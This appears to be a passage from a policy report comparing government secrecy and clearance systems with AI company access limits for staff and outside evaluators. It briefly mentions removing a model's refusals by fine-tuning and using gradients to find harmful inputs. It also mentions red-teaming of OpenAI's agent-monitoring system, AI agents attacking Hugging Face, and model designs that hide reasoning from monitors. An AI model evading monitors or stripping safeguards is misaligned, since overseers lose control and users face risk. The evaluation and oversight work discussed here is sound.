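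The 9/11 Commission (2004) blamed "excessive compartmentation" between agencies, among other failures. It traced the problem to incentives. Officials risked prosecution or dismissal for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little, and nobody was held responsible for the long-term harm of excessive secrecy. The commission wanted agencies to reward sharing and to replace their "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one.

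It proposed separating the facts in a report from the sources and methods behind them as soon as someone wrote it. Many officials could then read the facts, and the few who needed more could ask. The team head who sends Dr. Chen a summary without the recipe does the same thing.

The commission's evidence is the most relevant here to a company's question because it concerns information sharing among insiders, but it is also the least precise. The commission worked backward from one disaster and did not count the secrets that compartments had protected, so its findings can show that a withheld fact mattered, but not how often this happens.

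The commission had already noticed that sharing too much also had a cost. Officials anxious to avoid repeating the mistake were passing on practically every reported threat, "however dubious", even to the president. The Los Angeles Times (2004) described agencies getting in one another's way as they tried to piece together intelligence. The CIA seems to have changed less, since the commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, told the newspaper that a culture hostile to sharing secrets still hampered it.

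Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in December 2004 and told the president to build a shared system for information about terrorism. By 2009 the director's rules included a "responsibility to provide", and agencies had put large collections on common networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used one of those networks to copy hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department disconnected its cables from the military network. A year later President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider threat programs while continuing to share information. The leaks by Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira led to further restrictions.

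A leak usually has an identifiable culprit and date, so officials know what to fix. Failures to share information mostly go unnoticed until a disaster, which then creates pressure to share more. Each round of reform has responded to the latest failure, which helps explain why the rules now require officials both to share widely and to look only at what they need.

### Days, people and rooms

The system's first ongoing burden is the wait for clearance. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, publishes the latest official waiting times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The report's "High Risk" category includes Top Secret clearances.

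| What the clock measures | Period | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90 percent of cases | July to September 2025 | 157 |
| Investigation only, fastest 90 percent | April to June 2026 | 67 |
| Investigation only, all cases | April to June 2026 | 82 |
| Whole process, fastest 90 percent | July to September 2025 | 220 |
| Whole process, fastest 90 percent | January to March 2026 | 148 |

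The target for the whole process is 75 days. In late 2017 the fastest 90 percent of cases took an average of 380 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). The system has improved a good deal since then, but GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

ClearanceJobs reported an average wait of 243 days for a contractor's employee seeking a first Top Secret clearance, of which 20 went to starting the case, 97 to the investigation and 126 to the decision. More than half the wait came after the investigators had finished, so an AI company that hired more investigators could still have a backlog of cases awaiting a decision.

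These figures are less precise than they appear. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March reported that Top Secret investigations took 57 days "by the end of the quarter", while the next report gave 90 days for the same quarter. The lower figure may cover only the quarter's last weeks. GAO has said that official data on clearance times are not reliable enough for the Director of National Intelligence to oversee the process.

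The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of all workers in vetting start work after a preliminary check, before the full process ends. That check took an average of 24 days for High Risk jobs in spring 2026. Starting early is not an option for someone whose job is inside a special access program, which normally requires a final clearance.

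Continuous vetting has also added to the backlog of investigations. The backlog at the Pentagon agency that does most of them rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer, partly because people had to follow up alerts from the automated checks.

*Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012) reports that 4,917,751 people were officially eligible for access to secrets on October 1, 2012, and that the previous year's count included more than 1.4 million people with Top Secret clearances. Many of these people had no current access to any secret, and the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, counts people with and without access separately. At the Department of War, both groups were still growing in 2026, and the total includes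 people who have left but remain eligible. A company that used eligibility as its access list would likewise keep former employees on it.

The council publishes no comparable figures for SCIF space, so its cost is harder to estimate. In spring 2020, when the pandemic sent most office workers home, intelligence agencies staggered shifts because employees could not take SCI out of the building. In 2023, the Defense Department let program offices hold SAP discussions in ordinary SCIFs, which suggests that separate rooms had become a burden.

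### Complaints about special access programs

Senior officers have complained that SAPs shut out people they needed. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in January 2020 that the Defense Department was ridiculously overclassified. He had earlier commanded the Air Force's space forces, which kept many of their programs under special access.

At the end of 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed a new classification policy for space programs, replacing one about 20 years old. John Plumb, the official in charge of space policy, said in January 2024 that moving a program from special access down to ordinary Top Secret would greatly help commanders, and that he hoped allies would eventually see more too. Officials have not published how many programs left special access or how many partners gained access, so it is hard to tell whether the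 changes have resolved the complaints.

### From other firms to other teams

Larkfield, the hypothetical AI company, kept its research private before it had any compartments, so its rivals already bear the kind of loss that the patent studies measure. Compartments would add a loss among Larkfield's own staff. Neither patent study estimates this internal loss, because a secrecy order let the owner's scientists keep using the invention.

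With 31 people on each list, 589 of Larkfield's 620 employees would be outside any one compartment. Applying the 25 to 40 percent drop to them could overstate the loss, because a colleague can ask for a summary and a manager who sees both teams' work can bring them together. It could also understate the loss, because colleagues build on one another's work within days, while rival firms take years. The patent data can't show which difference matters more.

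The finding that short secrecy orders did no harm does not apply to a company whose files would otherwise be open, because colleagues there would have read about the invention the same day.

The wartime contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to a reliable partner, and Gross found no detectable loss of citations to their patents. He can't say whether the permissions were the reason, since the contractors also had the government as a customer. Still, the result fits the idea that compartments do less harm when people can get an exception quickly. Iaria and colleagues' results suggest that such exceptions matter most for the strongest researchers and for the best findings, which are also the ones a thief would want most.

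All these studies concern knowledge, so they apply much more to algorithmic insights than to model weights, which most of Larkfield's employees do not need.

Larkfield could also measure its own losses, and it would have an advantage over Gross because it could choose when the restrictions began. Gross depended on officials who happened to lift nearly all the wartime orders on one day. If Larkfield put half its teams into compartments in January and the rest in July, it could compare how long the two groups took over similar projects between those dates. With only a few dozen teams, the comparison would detect a large slowdown but probably miss a small one.

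## Current cases: what access limits cost AI research and outside review

An average across Larkfield's teams would also obscure which groups lose most from a short access list for the weights. Most employees need only the model's answers, but scientists who study how the model works and outside reviewers who check its safety often need more.

### Research that needs more than queries

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts outsiders' access into three levels. At the first level, an evaluator can ask the model questions and see the answers. At the second, the evaluator also gets some internal data, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and can train the model further on chosen examples. At the third, the evaluator can read the weights, the activations and the training data. The paper was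 published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, and draws on 39 experts. Google, which would have to grant such access to its own models, supported the work.

The third level also includes gradients, which are numbers showing how much an output would change if someone slightly changed a weight or part of the input. Suppose a Larkfield tester wants to know whether changing one token in a 20-token question would make the model behave badly. If the model knows 50,000 tokens, the number of altered questions is

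20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000.

A researcher with only query access has to try changes one by one, while one with gradients can roughly estimate the effect of every change in one calculation and then test the few hundred that look worst.

Some tests of dangerous abilities need the second level of access. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will also refuse a tester, and that refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past it. A tester who can train the model further can remove the refusals and measure the underlying ability. The company can also supply a version with the refusals already removed.

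Interpretability research depends most on access to a model's internals. Researchers record a model's activations while it answers, then change some of them and see whether the answer changes. If they could only record, they would know that a pattern accompanies an answer but not whether the pattern helps cause it. They also rewrite their code often as results come in, which the SL5 Task Force's draft standard would not allow inside its weight enclaves.

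Other work needs much less access. A study of whether a model helps beginners carry out a harmful task can use ordinary queries, because that is all a real beginner would have. Many attempts to get around a model's safeguards also need only ordinary queries.

The EU's code of practice tells companies to limit who can reach unreleased weights, but it also commits them to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". According to Hurel and colleagues, people still disagree about what "sufficient" means, so each company decides for itself how far to relax those limits for evaluators.

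### Reading rooms for auditors

The simplest way to stop outsiders from leaking a model is to give them only query access. Mistral, a French AI company, had reportedly shared a complete model with a few business partners when an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024. Discussing this leak in *Take SCIFs*, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish think that query access would prevent others like it but make audits too shallow, because testers would have to work largely by trial and error.

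One proposal would give auditors full access in a secure reading room modeled on a SCIF. Auditors would hand over their phones at the door, work freely inside and carry nothing out. In a less strict version, they would use a laptop with no ports and little software of its own that displays work running on the company's computers. The company could lock the laptop remotely if the auditor did something unusual.

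A reading room protects model weights much better than it protects algorithmic insights, because an auditor can't memorize the weights but could remember a design she understood.

Volkov and colleagues say that SCIFs give a lot of security for a small investment, but they leave the cost analysis to later work. They don't know whether the rooms would cut auditors' productivity by 20, 50 or 90 percent. In a three-week review of 15 working days, auditors would get 12, 7.5 or 1.5 days' worth of work done, respectively. Whether the investment is small depends on which figure is right, and a company could find out by timing a few audits. The auditors would also need a connection to the many chips that a large model runs on, so the room couldn't be entirely cut off.

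### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues made a matrix of access types and harm types, meant to help developers choose protections. They rate a combination high if the access is a primary means of doing the harm, medium if it substantially helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. This table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where they listed no risk.

| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Tampering | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure |
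|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

They conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that the right to change a model's internals carries the most. They rate even query access a medium theft risk, because a rival can train a copycat model on the answers.

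The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, come from published research, known incidents and expert opinion. The row for reading internals is too broad to guide a decision about interpretability. It covers both an evaluator who sees a few activations and one who can read all the weights, so a cautious company could refuse the first because of the danger from the second. Larkfield's four rights over weights separate these two kinds of access.

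Their suggested protections would be familiar to Karen Holt's security officer. To prevent theft, they recommend vetting evaluators, logging their sessions and having them work in environments from which nothing can be exported. They also recommend that credentials expire automatically and that the two organizations go through a checklist when the work ends, which amounts to a read-out.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

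In late summer 2026 a dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it is to apply such rules to secrets that people carry in their heads. It began when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigate on its premises for six days in total. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at another nonprofit, Redwood Research, joined them under contract to METR. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR took no payment for the work and that OpenAI could redact non-public information.

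The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mia Glaese, who leads research and safety at OpenAI, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher and OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators, objected internally that METR would not get enough access. He talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

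Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, were also worried about the design of future models. Today's leading models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of misbehavior. Some AI company staff were discussing designs that would reason longer and write down less. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel with about two dozen OpenAI staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

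On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and METR has since hired him.

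OpenAI confirmed on October 1 that it had parted with three people after finding that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On October 9 its research leaders said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. In the same statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

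The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the email nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

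Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. The government's rules support each side on different points. Someone with SCI access who discussed a compartment on a personal phone would break the rules even if the other person also had access, and self-deleting messages would make the violation worse by removing the record. But an SCI office would have had a list showing whether Greenblatt was approved to hear about a model's design, and it would have ended Wang's access when she no longer needed it. The Defense Department also generally puts its reasons for removing someone's special access in writing.

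OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned that China could steal the company's technology. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside reviewers or raise safety concerns, while OpenAI says it encourages such debate. If he is right, reviewers will lose information from people who are entitled to share it, and access lists will not show this loss.

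### METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced the broadest access that any leading AI company has publicly given an outside reviewer. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic told its staff to share information with them. METR may publish its findings without the company's approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

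Anthropic also told its staff not to share certain information with METR, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. A right to publish doesn't help METR with information it never receives. The OpenAI researchers wanted outside scrutiny of architectures because a model's design can determine how much of its reasoning people can read. METR could still measure from outside how often a model's written reasoning reveals its misbehavior, but it would have trouble telling whether a planned design would make that happen less often.

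METR is the only reviewer in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. It may describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removals. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that reviewers in the middle tier see less but can publish freely, while those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab.

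A review that METR published in November shows what such access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers learned from the review that the public wording was a little too reassuring, but they still had to take METR's word for most of the evidence.

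OpenAI's arrangement was shorter and narrower. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. On October 22, METR announced that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. A company has good reason to withhold a weakness in its monitoring until it has fixed the problem, but a reader can't tell whether a redaction was made for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

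Confidentiality can also hide how a company responds to criticism. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) discusses how OpenAI acted on a recommendation to state its safety thresholds more clearly. The review originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. METR removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, but left its conclusions unchanged.

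METR now opens some reports with a statement to reassure readers about redactions. According to the statement for its Hugging Face investigation, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. A commenter on LessWrong, where METR's staff had posted the report, argued that nobody should call a report independent when its subject can edit it and could refuse the reviewers access next time. If readers trust METR, the statement resolves the worry about editing but not the one about access, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back might soften a conclusion without any redaction.

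### Who decides what an overseer needs to know

In sensitive compartmented information (SCI) programs, the organization that holds a secret decides who needs to know it. Officials can use this rule to deny access to a spy, an auditor or an employee with an objection, since none of them needs the secret to do the program's work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside assessors protect a company against "self-confirmation", but they can hardly do that if the company alone chooses what they see.

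The US government deals with this by writing some overseers' access into law. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from within, have a legal right to records. By statute, classification or compartmentation alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse the inspector general of the intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Inspectors general wrote two of the most useful sources on the Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira cases.

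The law also lets an intelligence employee take an urgent concern to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The director then has seven days to pass it to the committees. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

These rights depend on the willingness to enforce them. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The committees got it after the inspector general told them it existed. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

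A company equivalent would need reviewers whose access does not depend on the managers they review, and someone above those managers to hear appeals. Anthropic has given METR much of the access, but Anthropic wrote the terms and decides what counts as architecture, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement. The law also does little to protect an employee in Korbak's position. A 2025 California statute protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power over the problem, but it does not cover reports to METR.

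One possible compromise on sharing model architecture would follow the government's rules for its most secret military programs. The Defense Secretary may share the details of a waived program with only the chair and senior minority member of each committee that oversees it. A company could likewise brief two named METR employees on its planned designs. They would promise not to describe a design but could say publicly whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. This would add two people to one compartment, far fewer than already know the design.

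### Researchers from other countries

A clearance system that admitted only citizens would shut out many of the people who do the research. MacroPolo, then the research arm of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the authors of papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is not a passport, and some of these researchers have since become citizens. But even if half of those educated abroad had done so, a citizens-only rule would still exclude nearly a third of the group:

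(100 − 37) ÷ 2 = 31.5 percent.

The AI companies don't publish the citizenship of people who work on their weights, so the effect on any one company could be larger or smaller.

A rule admitting only Americans to a company's most sensitive systems would also keep out foreign reviewers. Hurel and colleagues note that the British government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Under such a rule, its staff would again be limited to asking questions and reading answers on those systems. Even the U.S. government's SCI rules allow some exceptions for noncitizens.

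Past cases give a citizens-only rule mixed support. Theodore Hall, Aldrich Ames, John Walker and Teixeira were all American citizens. The rule would have excluded Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, who was a Chinese national, but also a great many colleagues who stole nothing. A foreign government can also threaten a researcher's family in its own country, which a background check on the researcher can't prevent. A company could address this risk more precisely by asking all staff about close relatives and contacts abroad, as the Defense Department asks Holt, and barring anyone at risk of such pressure from copying weights. They could still do most of their research.

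### The case for accepting the loss

Someone who favors strict limits can accept nearly all of this and still think the limits are justified. A company can make up for slow research by hiring more people or waiting, but it can't recover stolen weights. A leak would also undo much of the benefit of the safety research that wider access had helped, because a thief could ignore its results. Some of RAND's experts accepted the disruption of drastically cutting the list of people with access for the sake of security.

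Giving outside reviewers access also creates new targets for attackers, as the Mistral leak showed for business partners. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR applies need to know to its own staff, who can see only the records of models they are authorized for, and only from approved devices, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). But it is still a small nonprofit that holds material from several leading AI companies.

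Section 4's invented figures give a sense of the stakes. They put the annual chance that at least one of the 50 people able to copy Larkfield's weights would be willing to steal them at 0.5 percent. Six reviewers with the same right and the same honesty would raise it to 0.56 percent. If attackers could get at each reviewer ten times more easily than at an employee, the chance would roughly double:

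1 − 0.9999^50 × 0.999^6 = about 1.1 percent.

But reviewers rarely need permission to copy the weights. If Larkfield let them study the model in a reading room, the risk to the weights would barely increase.

The argument for strict limits is therefore stronger for algorithmic insights, especially a design that would give a rival government a lead of a year or more. But reviewers can do the most good if they learn about a new design before the company trains a model on it, which is also when the secret is worth the most.
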